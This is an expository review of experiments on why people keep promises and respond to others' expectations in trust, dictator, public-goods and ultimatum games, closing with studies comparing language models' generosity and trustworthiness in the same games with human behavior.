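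Suppose Max chats with Eva and promises to roll, while Paul makes the same promise to Lena. The computer then makes Max a dictator and, in half of all cases, gives him a new recipient. If he gets Lena, he learns of the switch and can read her chat with Paul, but she doesn't know that anything has changed. Max therefore knows that she expects as much from her dictator as Eva would have. If he wants to avoid disappointing people, he should treat Lena as he would have treated Eva, but if he only wants to keep his own word, he has no obligation to Lena because he promised her nothing.

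Dictators who had promised to roll did so 73 percent of the time when they stayed with the person they had promised, but only 54 percent of the time when they faced a stranger who held someone else's promise. Their average beta was almost the same in both cases (0.80 and 0.76), so guilt aversion can't easily explain the gap.

The promise seems to have mattered more than having chatted with the partner. Dictators who had made no promise rolled about as often for their chat partner (52 percent) as for a stranger (54 percent), so chatting alone does not seem to have made them treat someone better.

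Vanberg also compared how dictators treated strangers who had and had not received a promise. Among dictators who had made a promise to someone else, average beta was 0.76 when the new recipient had received a promise and 0.62 when she hadn't, yet they cooperated at nearly the same rate, 54 and 52 percent. This seems to be weak evidence against guilt aversion. The second figure comes from only 56 choices, so a true effect of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

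### Promises that never arrived

In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) studied promises that nobody received. They had 108 pairs of students at Tilburg University play the trust game with the die. Every trustee could write a message, but the experimenters delivered a random half of the messages and gave the other trustors a blank sheet. Before choosing, both players knew whether the message had arrived.

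An undelivered promise can't raise the trustor's expectations. Even so, 39 percent of trustees who wrote one cooperated, compared with 11 percent of those whose undelivered messages contained no promise. Average beta was 0.48 in both groups.

This fits the idea that people feel bound by their own words, but trustworthy people may just be more likely to write promises. Ismayilov and Potters reply that some trustees apparently cooperated only if their message arrived, yet wrote no promise. If these trustees did not mind breaking an undelivered promise, they would have done better to write one, since it would have made the trustor more likely to go in. This reply assumes trustees planned their messages very carefully. The comparison also depends on just 18 trustees who made no promise, two of whom cooperated. Self-selection remains at least as plausible an explanation as people feeling bound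 by their words.

Trustees cooperated more when their message was delivered, whether they had made a promise (59 percent instead of 39) or not (45 percent instead of 11). Guilt aversion might explain the increase among those who promised, but it's hard to see why a message without a promise would create an expectation that trustees would feel guilty about disappointing. A dislike of lying explains neither increase, because a trustee who doesn't cooperate breaks the promise whether or not anyone read it. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that a delivered message may make the two players feel less like strangers.

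### Ready-made promises

If people dislike lying whatever the wording, they should be as likely to keep a promise on a printed form as one in their own words. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) tested this by giving each of 48 trustees two sheets, one blank and one that read "I promise to choose Roll", and letting the trustee choose which to send to the trustor.

Of the 41 people who sent the ready-made promise, 61 percent kept it, compared with 75 percent of those who wrote their own promise in the matching 2006 treatment. That difference could be due to chance. The difference among trustors was much clearer. After a handwritten promise, 92 percent of them went in, compared with 56 percent after a ready-made one, the same share as when nobody could write. Trustors who received the ready-made promise put the chance of cooperation at 50 percent on average, compared with 66 percent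 for those who received a handwritten one.

Charness and Dufwenberg interpret these results as mostly supporting guilt aversion, because the promises that raised expectations more also went with more cooperation. But guilt aversion doesn't predict which messages people will believe. The results would also have fit the theory if the printed promises had been just as convincing and trustees had kept them just as often.

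The two groups of promisers also differed. Only 57 percent of trustees made a promise when they had to write it themselves, but 85 percent did when they only had to pick a sheet. The second group probably included more people who never meant to keep their word, which would lower its rate of promise keeping whichever explanation is right.

In 2006, Charness and Dufwenberg argued that a fixed dislike of lying was not a major factor in their data. In 2008, after seeing Vanberg's results, they took what they called a more balanced view, in which guilt aversion and a dislike of lying each explain part of human motivation.

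### Do expectations matter when the promise is one's own?

Vanberg's argument has a gap. When Max faces Lena, her expectations come from Paul's promise, so Max may not feel responsible for them. He might still care about expectations he created himself. Ederer and Stremitzer (2014) make this point in *Promises and Expectations* and designed an experiment that changes the expectations while keeping the promise the same.

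A merchant promises a customer to ship goods through a canal that may turn out to be closed. She expects the goods if the canal is probably open, and expects little if it is probably closed. If the canal turns out to be open, the merchant has made the same promise and is equally able to keep it in both cases, but he would disappoint her more by breaking it if she had expected the goods.

In the experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played a version of the trust game. The trustee sent a message, and the trustor decided whether to opt in. Both players then learned whether the trustee had a five-in-six or a one-in-six chance of being able to share. Assuming he would be able to share, each trustee chose among five options for both situations, from keeping 14 dollars and giving nothing to keeping 10 and giving 12. The trustor found out afterwards whether the trustee had been able to share, so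 the trustee couldn't blame bad luck if he chose to give nothing.

Trustees who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 when sharing had been likely and $6.48 when it had been unlikely, a small but statistically highly significant difference. Among trustees who had made no promise, the difference was not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people care about another person's expectations only if they made that person a promise.

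The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be about the same size in both. Trustees who made both choices side by side may also have felt they were supposed to give different answers for each.

Trustees who had promised thought that the trustor expected 7.18 dollars on average when sharing was likely and 1.28 dollars when it was unlikely. This difference of 5.90 dollars changed what they gave by only 60 cents, or about 10 cents per dollar. When sharing was unlikely, they gave about five times what they thought the trustor expected. Guilt aversion alone doesn't explain giving more than expected, because the trustee has no guilt left to avoid once the trustor gets what she expected.

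Trustees who made no promise gave roughly 4.60 dollars on average, about 2.20 less than those who did. Some of that gap probably exists because people who make promises differ from those who don't. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that expectations explain almost twice as much of the variation in giving as promises do, but they advise caution because they didn't assign promises at random. Their estimate also counts expectations only when the trustee made a promise, so some of the promise's own effect may be attributed to expectations.

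### Varying promises and expectations together

In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues tried to vary both in one experiment. They repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome but set the chance of a switch at either 25 or 75 percent. Everyone knew the chance before stating their beliefs. A recipient has more reason to trust a promise when she will probably keep the partner who made it, and dictators understood this. Among dictators who had made a promise, average beta was 0.80 when a switch was unlikely and 0.66 when it was likely.

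If guilt aversion explains promise keeping, dictators who stayed with their partners should have kept their promises more often when beta was higher. They kept 51 percent of them when beta was high and 58 percent when it was low, a difference that could be due to chance. Dufwenberg and his coauthors report no support for the theory here, which is notable because he helped invent it.

A dislike of breaking one's word explained the results better, but only in one of the two conditions. When a switch was likely, dictators kept 58 percent of their own promises and honored 28 percent of other people's. When a switch was unlikely, they kept 51 percent and honored 47 percent, which is not a statistically clear difference. It's unclear why the chance of a switch should matter if people simply hate to break their word.

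The 47 and 28 percent cooperation rates both come from dictators who had made a promise to one person and then faced a stranger who had received a promise from someone else. They cooperated more when the stranger had reason to expect more, as guilt aversion predicts. But by Ederer and Stremitzer's account, the stranger's expectations shouldn't have mattered, because the dictators had promised the stranger nothing. This result is less secure than the others because Di Bartolomeo and colleagues didn't measure dictators' beliefs about their new recipients, and the 47 percent comes from only 47 choices.

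Together, the experiments make it hard to believe that promises work only by raising expectations. The best evidence is Vanberg's 19-point gap between keeping one's own promise and honoring someone else's, because he assigned partners at random and beta barely differed between the two cases. The evidence that expectations have an effect of their own is weaker. Ederer and Stremitzer's result is the cleanest, but the effect is small, and in Rome expectations seemed to matter for strangers' promises but not for people's own.

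Even the case for commitment may depend on the setting. Vanberg's students exchanged messages before either knew who would be the dictator, so two students who both promised to roll had in effect made a deal. People may honor a deal for its own sake but keep a one-sided promise, like those in the original trust game, mainly because the other person is relying on it. Either way, keeping a promise is poor evidence of guilt aversion, because the person or language model that keeps it may be responding to its own words and not to what anyone expects.

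## Do people still respond when the experimenter controls the expectations?

Most early tests of guilt aversion found that people who reported a higher beta were more generous. The false consensus effect can produce this pattern without any guilt. Suppose half of all trustees share because they like equal payoffs, and the rest keep the money. Everyone assumes that others are a little like themselves, so the sharers guess that 54 percent of trustees share, and the keepers guess 40 percent. When the experimenter asks the trustees what trustors expect, they have little else to go on and give the same figures. Average beta is then 0.54 among sharers and 0.40 among keepers, the same averages Charness and Dufwenberg found when nobody could write notes. In this example the choices, or the tastes behind them, cause the beliefs. Paying for accurate guesses doesn't help, because the trustees already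 believe what they report.

### Showing people what the other player expects

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, avoided this problem with a disclosed-belief design. They asked recipients how much they thought dictators would give, and showed each dictator her own recipient's answer before she chose. A dictator's generosity can't influence a guess that a stranger has already written down, so if gifts rise with guesses, the guesses must be affecting the gifts.

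The design works only if recipients don't know that dictators will see their guesses. Otherwise, a recipient who thought dictators were guilt-averse could gain by overstating what he expected to receive. The researchers therefore asked recipients to predict the outcome, rewarded accurate guesses, and told the dictators that the recipients hadn't known their guesses would be shared. Dhami and colleagues, who later used the same method, point out that nobody lied to the participants and that none of them complained when they found out, though some might call the method deceptive. They concede that people who have taken part in one such experiment might answer less honestly in the next.

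The first experiment was a dictator game with 84 pairs of students in Stockholm. Each dictator received an envelope with six 20-kronor notes, worth about 15 dollars in total, and her recipient's guess. She went behind a screen, took as many notes as she liked and sealed the envelope, so even the experimenters couldn't tell how much she gave. Recipients expected 32 percent of the money on average and received 24 percent. The correlation between guess and gift was −0.075 (p = 0.497), so dictators gave no more to recipients who expected more.

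The other two experiments were trust games with students in Bergen, Norway. In one, the trustor could keep 50 kroner or send it all, in which case the experimenters multiplied it by five. The trustee could then return any multiple of 50 kroner. On average, the 88 trustors who sent their money expected to get back 41 percent of the enlarged sum and got 43 percent. But the amount a trustee returned was barely correlated with what his own trustor expected (r = 0.085, p = 0.434).

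The last experiment repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's die game, without notes, with 44 pairs. The correlation between the trustor's guess and the trustee's decision to roll was −0.071 (p = 0.646). Trustees who rolled had seen an average guess of 42 percent, and those who kept the money had seen 46 percent. In the original experiment, trustees reported their own beliefs, which averaged 54 percent among those who rolled and 40 percent among those who kept the money. The two samples are small and come from different countries, but the game was the same and about as many people cooperated. False consensus is the obvious explanation for the difference.

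These results rule out a strong average effect but not a weak one. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with true correlations of up to about 0.14 in the dictator game, 0.29 in the first trust game and 0.23 in the second. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude only that if Scandinavian students are guilt-averse, the effect is small. The guesses were also about what people in the other room would do in general, so a dictator who reads that her recipient expects an average gift of 40 kronor may not feel that he is counting on her.

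### When some people give more and others give less

The average response can be zero even when individuals respond, if they respond in opposite ways. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) looked for this in *Surprising Gifts* by asking each dictator how much she would give for each of many possible guesses by the recipient, so they could see how each dictator's giving changed with the guess.

Dhami and colleagues report that the correlation across all dictators was again indistinguishable from zero. But for 54 percent of them, gifts varied significantly with the recipient's guess. About 70 percent of these dictators gave more when the recipient expected more, as guilt aversion predicts, and about 30 percent gave less.

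Khalmetski and his coauthors attribute the second pattern to surprise-seeking, the pleasure of exceeding someone's expectations. A gift of 40 kronor pleasantly surprises a recipient who expects 20 but disappoints one who expects 60. A dictator who enjoys surprising people but doesn't mind disappointing them therefore has less reason to give 40 to the second recipient. The explanation is plausible, but guilt-averse dictators outnumbered surprise-seekers by more than two to one, so the surprise-seekers must have changed their gifts by more for the two groups to cancel out. Some of them may also simply have resented recipients who expected a lot.

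People who answer a long list of nearly identical questions may feel that their answers ought to differ. *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) responds to this worry by citing a 2017 trust-game experiment in which people behaved similarly whether they answered for every possible expectation or made a single ordinary choice. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because it comes from one comparison in one game.

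### When expectations seem unreasonable

The same person may also respond differently to modest and greedy expectations. Battigalli and Dufwenberg suspected this and gave the example of a taxi driver who expects all of a traveler's money. *The limits of guilt* (Balafoutas and Fornwagner, 2017) studied this in the dictator game. Attanasi and colleagues report that this study and two other experiments found that gifts rise with the recipient's expectations up to a point and then fall. They also cite other experiments in which trustees responded more to expectations they considered legitimate.

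If this is right, the standard formula overstates guilt when expectations are high. A more realistic version would count only the part of the expectation that seems fair, but it would also require an account of fairness.

However, unreasonable expectations don't explain the Stockholm result. Only six of the 84 recipients there guessed more than half, and when Ellingsen and colleagues left them out, the correlation was −0.008.

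### Does it matter whose money is at stake?

In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory, a person feels guilty only about reducing someone's payoff below what that person expected. Attanasi and colleagues tested whether guilt requires this, using groups of three students in Lyon. Player A starts with 17 euros, B with 10 and C with 3. A can send B 2.50 euros, taken from A's own money in some games and from C's in others. B then either passes on all of it or keeps 2 euros and passes on 50 cents. The experimenters double whatever B passes on and give it to A or C, depending on the game.

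This makes four games. In some of them A has money at stake in B's decision, and in others A is only a bystander. The same is true of C. In half of the experiment, each B said what he would do for each of four possible expectations held by A, and in the other half for each of four held by C. There were 96 Bs, and on average across the games they behaved as follows:

| What B did as the other player's expectations rose | Share of Bs |
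|---|---|
| Always kept the 2 euros | 57% |
| Always passed everything on | 5% |
| Switched from keeping to passing on | 26% |
| Switched from passing on to keeping | 6% |
| Some other pattern | 6% |

Guilt aversion predicts the pattern in the third row, which was about equally common whether or not the person with the expectations had money at stake. Attanasi and colleagues conclude that people feel guilty about falling short of what others believe they will do, even if somebody else bears the cost.

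The experiment was too small to support this conclusion firmly. The researchers calculated that they would have needed at least 669 participants to reliably detect even the clearest difference between games, and they had 288. Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't fit the theory well, because a person who lives up to a bystander's expectations doesn't save the bystander any money. The person may be treating the expectation as a sign of what people normally do or ought to do, and following that.

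The researchers also estimated that the average B would give up about 31 cents to avoid disappointing someone by one euro, a guilt sensitivity (theta) of 0.31. Passing everything on costs B 2 euros and gives the other player 4 euros, so B needs a theta of at least 0.5 to do it, even when the other player is certain that he will. A B with the average theta therefore keeps the money, as most Bs did.

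### Public-goods games

Early evidence on public goods, such as the 2011 experiment on how wording affects contributions, relied on players' self-reported beliefs, so false consensus is a problem there too. Dhami and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what players knew about each other's expectations. They used groups of two because in a larger group each player would have to think about what several people expect of several others.

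In the main experiment, 222 students in Qingdao, China, each had 20 tokens and guessed how much their partner would contribute. In the private version of the game, half the players then decided how much to contribute for each of the 21 guesses their partner might have made. These players knew their partner was unaware of this.

Expectations mattered much more here than in the dictator games. The correlation between the partner's guess and the player's contribution was 0.47 across all decisions, and it was significant for 74 percent of players. Among players with a significant slope, 95 percent had a positive one, and they contributed on average 0.74 tokens more for every extra token their partner expected.

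Dhami and colleagues describe 95 percent of their subjects as guilt-averse, but this leaves out everyone without a significant slope. Among all the players who made these decisions, the figure is about 70 percent.

The same students also played a public version, in which both partners knew each other's guesses and knew that the other knew. The correlation was similar, at 0.43. About 30 percent of players contributed significantly different amounts in the two versions, and roughly as many of them gave more in public as gave less. The researchers interpret this as a sign that some people care how others interpret their motives, as in guilt from blame. But if fear of blame were the main reason for the difference, one might expect most of these players to give more in public.

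In a second experiment, with 308 students in Tianjin, each informed player saw a single real guess, as in the study by Ellingsen and his coauthors. The correlation between guess and contribution was not significant at the 5 percent level in any version of the game, but the researchers found a significant effect when they pooled 255 of the choices in a regression. Players contributed roughly 0.2 to 0.4 tokens more for each extra token their partner expected, compared with 0.74 tokens among the responsive players in Qingdao.

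Players' desire to match contributions might also explain these effects. Because of false consensus, a partner who guesses 18 tokens probably plans to contribute a lot herself. A player who likes to match others' contributions would then give more after seeing a high guess, even if he felt no guilt. This can't happen in a dictator game, because the recipient contributes nothing. That difference might explain why expectations seem to matter more in public goods games, although Dhami and colleagues suggest instead that results from dictator games often don't carry over to games in which both players act.

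The regression offers some support for matching. A player's own prediction of the partner's contribution had a coefficient of 1.12, compared with 0.40 for the partner's expectation. The 1.12 is hard to interpret, because players reported those predictions themselves and generous people may expect others to be generous. Controlling for the predictions also doesn't rule out matching, because players made them before seeing their partner's guess and could have changed their minds afterwards.

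### Guilt or a dislike of inequality?

Stringhi (2026) tested guilt aversion without trying to control beliefs. He doubled what the trustor could gain or lose and left the trustee's payoffs unchanged.

| Euros for the trustor and the trustee | Trustor stays out | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 11 |
| Doubled stakes | 8 and 4 | 16 and 8 | 0 and 11 |

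Sharing costs the trustee 3 euros in both versions. If a guilt-averse trustee is sure that the trustor expects him to share, keeping the money would let her down by 8 euros in the ordinary game and by 16 in the doubled one. The theta he needs to share falls from 0.375 to about 0.19, so guilt aversion predicts that sharing will not fall. An altruist should also share at least as often, because the same sacrifice now does the trustor twice as much good. An inequality-averse trustee should share less often, because sharing used to make the payoffs equal but now leaves him 8 euros behind, while keeping the money leaves him 11 ahead in both versions.

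In the experiment, 128 participants at Bocconi University in Milan played eight rounds, each with a new partner. Trustees shared 44.1 percent of the time with ordinary stakes and 20.3 percent with doubled stakes. Trustors seem to have anticipated this, since the share who chose to trust fell from 34.4 to 14.1 percent.

A defender of guilt aversion could reply that expectations fell too. Over the eight rounds, average beta was 0.35 with ordinary stakes and 0.20 with doubled stakes. The average trustee therefore thought that the trustor expected about 2.80 euros with ordinary stakes and 3.20 with doubled stakes, so his potential guilt hardly changed. Stringhi derives his prediction by assuming that beta is at least 0.5 once the trustor goes in, because a selfish trustor would otherwise stay out. Trustees reported beliefs well below that, although the question also covered trustors who stayed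 out. If trust collapsed for some other reason, even guilt-averse trustees might have shared less.

The first round makes this reply much less convincing. Participants had not yet learned how others behaved, and average beta was 0.37 with ordinary stakes and 0.29 with doubled stakes. On average, trustees thus thought that trustors expected about 3 euros in the ordinary game and 4.70 in the doubled one. Not sharing should therefore have caused more guilt in the doubled game, but only 16 percent of trustees shared in it, compared with 44 percent in the ordinary game.

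Beta and sharing were still clearly correlated in these data (0.45), as in the early experiments, so the usual evidence for guilt aversion can appear even where guilt doesn't seem to be the main motive. The experiment shows that a dislike of being behind can outweigh guilt, but it can't separate the two motives when sharing makes payoffs equal, because both then favor sharing. In the three-player games in Lyon, where no choice by B could make payoffs equal, the researchers classified 26 percent of Bs as guilt-averse and only 5 percent as inequality-averse.

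### Guilt or reciprocity?

Reciprocity has the opposite effect to guilt. A trustee who wants to repay kindness shares less when the trustor expects more back, because the decision to trust then looks less kind. If some trustees are guilt-averse and others reciprocal, or if one person has both motives, the effects may offset each other and make expectations look unimportant.

*Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell these people apart. In the game, the trustor can end a partnership, which gives each player 1 euro, or continue it. If she continues, the trustee can share, which gives each of them 2 euros, or take all 4.

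The researchers asked trustees to imagine that they had taken the 4 euros and could now give some back. Each trustee wrote down how much he would return if the trustor had thought there was no chance of his sharing, a 10 percent chance, and so on up to 100 percent. The shape of his answers indicates his motives:

- Guilt aversion makes the repayment rise with her expectations.
- Reciprocity makes it fall.
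- A mixture can produce a U shape, in which he repays a trustor who expected little because she was kind, and one who expected a lot because he let her down.
- A flat line above zero means that the two motives balance, and zero throughout means that he is selfish.

Of the 160 trustees, 138 gave answers that fit one of these patterns, and guilt was the stronger motive for 81 of those 138. When the researchers estimated the strength of both motives for all 160, they found at least a little of each in 88. Sorting people into guilt-averse and reciprocal types oversimplifies, since many seem to be both.

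These repayments were hypothetical, and it is easy to be generous with imaginary money, but trustees whose answers showed more guilt aversion also shared more often when the money was real. In some sessions, the researchers showed the trustor her partner's answers before they played. When those answers showed strong guilt aversion, trustors trusted more and trustees shared more, which suggests that trustors took the answers seriously and were right to do so.

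### How many people are guilt-averse?

Nobody seems to have combined these experiments in a meta-analysis or repeated the main ones on a large scale, so any estimate has to come from comparing individual studies.

| Setting | Researchers | Share who fit guilt aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner | about 38% |
| Three-player trust games | Attanasi and colleagues (2023) | 26% |
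| Two-player public-goods game | Dhami and colleagues | about 70% |
| Unpaid questions about a trust game | Attanasi and colleagues (2025) | 51% |

The first and third figures are the share of people who responded significantly to expectations, multiplied by the share of those who responded in the direction guilt aversion predicts. The studies don't all use the same criterion, so small differences between the rows mean little. The two highest figures are the least reliable, because one may partly reflect matching and the other involves no real money. A reasonable estimate is that a quarter to two-fifths of people respond as guilt aversion predicts when they give up real money and can't learn anything about the other player's generosity from her expectations.

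Even that estimate may be too high for ordinary situations, because all four studies asked people to respond to a whole range of expectations, which draws attention to those expectations. On the other hand, promises might raise the figure, and none of these games let players make them. Guilt aversion may hardly appear when sharing would leave the trustee with less than the other player. With ordinary stakes, Stringhi classified none of his trustees as guilt-averse and 16 percent as inequality-averse. With doubled stakes, the figures were 3 percent and 12 percent.

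If only a minority of people are guilt-averse, and some of the others respond in the opposite way, researchers who show each person a single expectation will often find no effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1, they would need about 780 pairs, more than nine times as many as in the Stockholm dictator game.

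## How do language models behave in trust and dictator games?

Most people give something away in trust and dictator games, even though only a minority seem to respond to what others expect of them. Most language models also give something away, and many give more than people do.

Horton (2023) proposed using language models as simulated participants in economic experiments. Mei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play dictator and trust games and compared them with tens of thousands of people. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compiles fifteen such comparisons, Mei and colleagues found the models statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person on average, though more concerned with the other player's payoff. Xie and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play as 53 invented people. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans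 and colleagues, 2025) reports that it sent a median of 70 percent of its money as a trustor.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. A model's average can also match the human average by chance, so it matters more whether its choices respond to the same things as people's do. Guilt aversion is most relevant to trustees and dictators, because they decide how much someone else ends up with.

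### What trustees return

Ou and colleagues tested three chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, in a trust game between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players start with 12 points. The trustor sends 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the amount triples, and the trustee can return any part of their new total. The researchers compared the chatbots with 82 women from an earlier laboratory experiment with the same rules.

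Human and chatbot trustors both sent about half their points on average. Human trustees returned 17 percent of what they held, and chatbots returned between 23 and 32 percent. These figures are lower than the usual human average of 37 percent partly because they count the trustee's own 12 points. If a trustor sends 6 points, the trustee holds 30, and 17 percent of that is about 5 points, or 28 percent of the 18 the trustee received. The average trustor therefore lost a little by trusting a person and gained a little by trusting any of the chatbots.

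The researchers also told the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish people. They compared the results with those of participants who had given less than 10 percent, or at least 30 percent, in a dictator game.

| Share returned in the one-shot game | No persona (all participants) | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude | 23% | 0% | 38% |
| Bard | 27% | 17% | 37% |
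| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 7% | 50% |

In the trust game, people who gave little as dictators returned almost as much as those who gave generously. But for Claude and ChatGPT-4, a few words about personality changed the share returned by around 40 percentage points. Across all the games, the persona had at least twice as much effect as the choice of chatbot.

The chatbots responded much less than humans did to how much the trustor sent. In a six-round version of the game, human trustees returned about 3 percentage points more when the trustor sent 10 percentage points more of her endowment. Claude returned 1 point more, Bard returned 0.3 points more, and ChatGPT-4 showed no clear response. When a die roll could end the game early, Bard returned less to trustors who sent more. A guilt-averse trustee should respond to the size of the transfer because a trustor who sends more probably expects more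 back, and a reciprocal trustee should respond because a larger transfer is kinder. The chatbots' weak and erratic responses are therefore poor evidence for either motive.

Ou and colleagues' experiment is flawed as evidence about guilt aversion because they asked each chatbot to play both sides of 30 one-shot games at a time. The 600 to 700 games per chatbot and persona therefore came from only about two dozen requests, and a chatbot that had already chosen the trustor's move had little need to infer what the trustor expected.

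### Forecasting what a trustee will return

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested 20 models, some as recent as GPT-5.2. It used a more elaborate method to elicit what a model assumes about trustees before it has seen any evidence.

Each test starts from an arbitrary return rate, say 90 percent. A program simulates five trust games in which the trustor sends 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars, respectively. The money triples, and each dollar has a 90 percent chance of coming back. The model reads the five results and predicts what share of 100 tokens the next trustee will return. This prediction becomes the return rate for five new games, and the process runs for 30 rounds.

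Suppose a model's answers give one-quarter weight to a prior estimate that trustees return 40 percent, and three-quarters weight to the five games. If a chain starts at 90 percent, the model's answer will average 77.5 percent in the first round and about 68 percent in the second. After 20 rounds, it will be very close to 40 percent from any starting point. The researchers ran 270 of these chains per model, 30 from each of nine starting points.

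GPT-4.1's answers came closest to the human distribution, which averages 37 percent. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people make. Answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two different values.

The prompt behind these figures asks what "player B" will do, so the answers are first-order beliefs about other people, though Yan and colleagues interpret them as a measure of the models' own trustworthiness. GPT-5.2 might return a lot itself while predicting that the average trustee would return little. The researchers did test the link between beliefs and behavior in GPT-4.1, by showing it one earlier game and then having it play the trustee. Its choices correlated at 0.82 with predictions that combined the earlier game with its own assumptions about trustees, but the correlation was still 0.79 when the predictions used the earlier game alone. GPT-4.1 therefore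 seems mainly to have followed the example. It may have inferred from the example what a trustor would expect, or it may just have copied it.

GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on the trustor's warmth and competence. When the researchers described her as neither warm nor competent, the model predicted that the trustee would return 18 percent. The prediction rose to 20 percent when she was only competent, about 35 percent when she was only warm, and 45 percent when she was both. This pattern is consistent with guilt aversion, since theta can be higher toward some people than others, but it is also consistent with simply liking kind people more.

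### What dictators give

People give away about 28 percent of the money in dictator games on average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether each of twelve open models gave an average amount within five percentage points of that figure, and none did.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in more depth. With no persona, the model gave an anonymous recipient 46.4 percent of 100 units, close to the 49.1 percent it gave when the prompt described it as generous. Changing one word, so that the prompt described it as selfish, reduced the gift to 22.1 percent, which is still nearly as much as the average person gives.

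Guilt aversion alone would explain a gift of 46 percent only if the model predicted that recipients expected about that much. Recipients in the Stockholm dictator game expected less, 32 percent on average. The model might overestimate what recipients expect, or it might follow a norm of equal sharing regardless of expectations. There is some evidence that people hold such a norm. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of models that act on someone's behalf, people rated different gifts in a dictator game. Their ratings rose up to an equal split of 5 units and fell for larger gifts.

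Averages also don't show how the choices are distributed. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) ran 10,000 dictator games with each of ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. Most models gave either nothing or half. People's choices vary more. About 36 percent give nothing, 17 percent give half, 5 percent give everything, and the rest give various other amounts.

The simple guilt formula would produce the models' pattern, because it makes a dictator give either nothing or what she thinks the recipient expects, which could well be half. Inequality aversion produces the same pattern. In the standard version, a dictator gives nothing if being a dollar ahead bothers her less than losing 50 cents would, and gives half if it bothers her more. Choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations unless the recipient expects something other than an equal split.

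Ma gave each model a random age, sex, income, education and personality type in every game, and compared the effects with those in human studies. GPT-4o matched none of the human demographic patterns. A higher household income made Gemma and Llama models more generous but Phi-3 and Qwen models less so. Some of the models may not have understood the game. Only 5 percent of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B described payoffs that added up correctly, compared with 96 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at arithmetic, but their personas may be no more realistic.

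### Is there a general tendency to be generous?

A model might give half in a dictator game only because it has read about dictator games. Zhang and colleagues looked for a more general explanation in Llama's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into simpler components called features, and identified the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

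They then changed the features directly. When they kept the generous prompt but gave one group of about 330 features the values from the selfish prompt, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 lowered it by only 0.6 points.

The researchers also combined the features into a single adjustment that makes the model more or less generous, and tried it in other games. As a trustor, Llama sent 16.4 percent of its money with no adjustment, 43.2 percent when adjusted to be more generous, and 2.8 percent when adjusted to be less generous. The same adjustment barely changed its answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles, so it wasn't just raising every number the model produced.

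This suggests that something in the model affects generosity across games. But the researchers found it by telling the model to play generous and selfish characters, so it may represent a role the model can adopt rather than a motive behind its ordinary choices. Those ordinary choices weren't especially consistent either. The model gave away 46 percent as a dictator but only 16 percent as a trustor, even though money sent by a trustor is normally multiplied and so helps the other player more. An inequality-averse trustor might send less because the multiplication lets a smaller transfer equalize payoffs. Or the model might have treated the trust game as an investment and expected a poor return.

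### When the other player can say no

In an **ultimatum game**, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Human proposers offer about 40 percent on average. A large offer is weaker evidence of generosity than a large gift in a dictator game, because the proposer may be afraid of rejection. But the most detailed evidence on how models respond to stakes and partners comes from the ultimatum game.

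Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a user, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers first collected 100 replies for each combination, then reduced this to 50 because the replies varied so little. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder.

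| Model | Average offer | Change when the sum is ten times larger | Change when the responder is a person, not an AI | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | none | +7 points | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | +6 points | −24 points | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | −5 points | +27 points | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −9 points | none | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | −5 points | +7 points | 47% |
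| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −13 points | +13 points | 36% |

("None" means that the estimated change was not statistically significant.)

The models' average offers ranged from almost nothing to two-thirds of the money, so the result of any study of language models depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. The effect of the partner's identity varied even more, with DeepSeek-R1 much more generous to people and Gemma much less.

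The offers also depended on whose money was at stake. When Llama 3.3 played for itself, it offered another AI about 92 percent of 10 dollars. When a user asked how to divide the user's own money with an AI, it suggested offering roughly 20 percent. GPT-5 mini offered a person about 18 percent when it played for itself, but advised users to offer another person only 3 or 4 percent, which many people would reject.

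DeepSeek-R1's generosity to people could reflect a belief that people expect a fair share and an AI doesn't, or it could just be a precaution against rejection, since people are known for rejecting low offers. The models' stated reasons favor the second explanation, because they usually justified generous offers by the risk of rejection, even when they used the language of fairness. Araujo and Uhlig warn that these stated reasons may not be what produced the offers.

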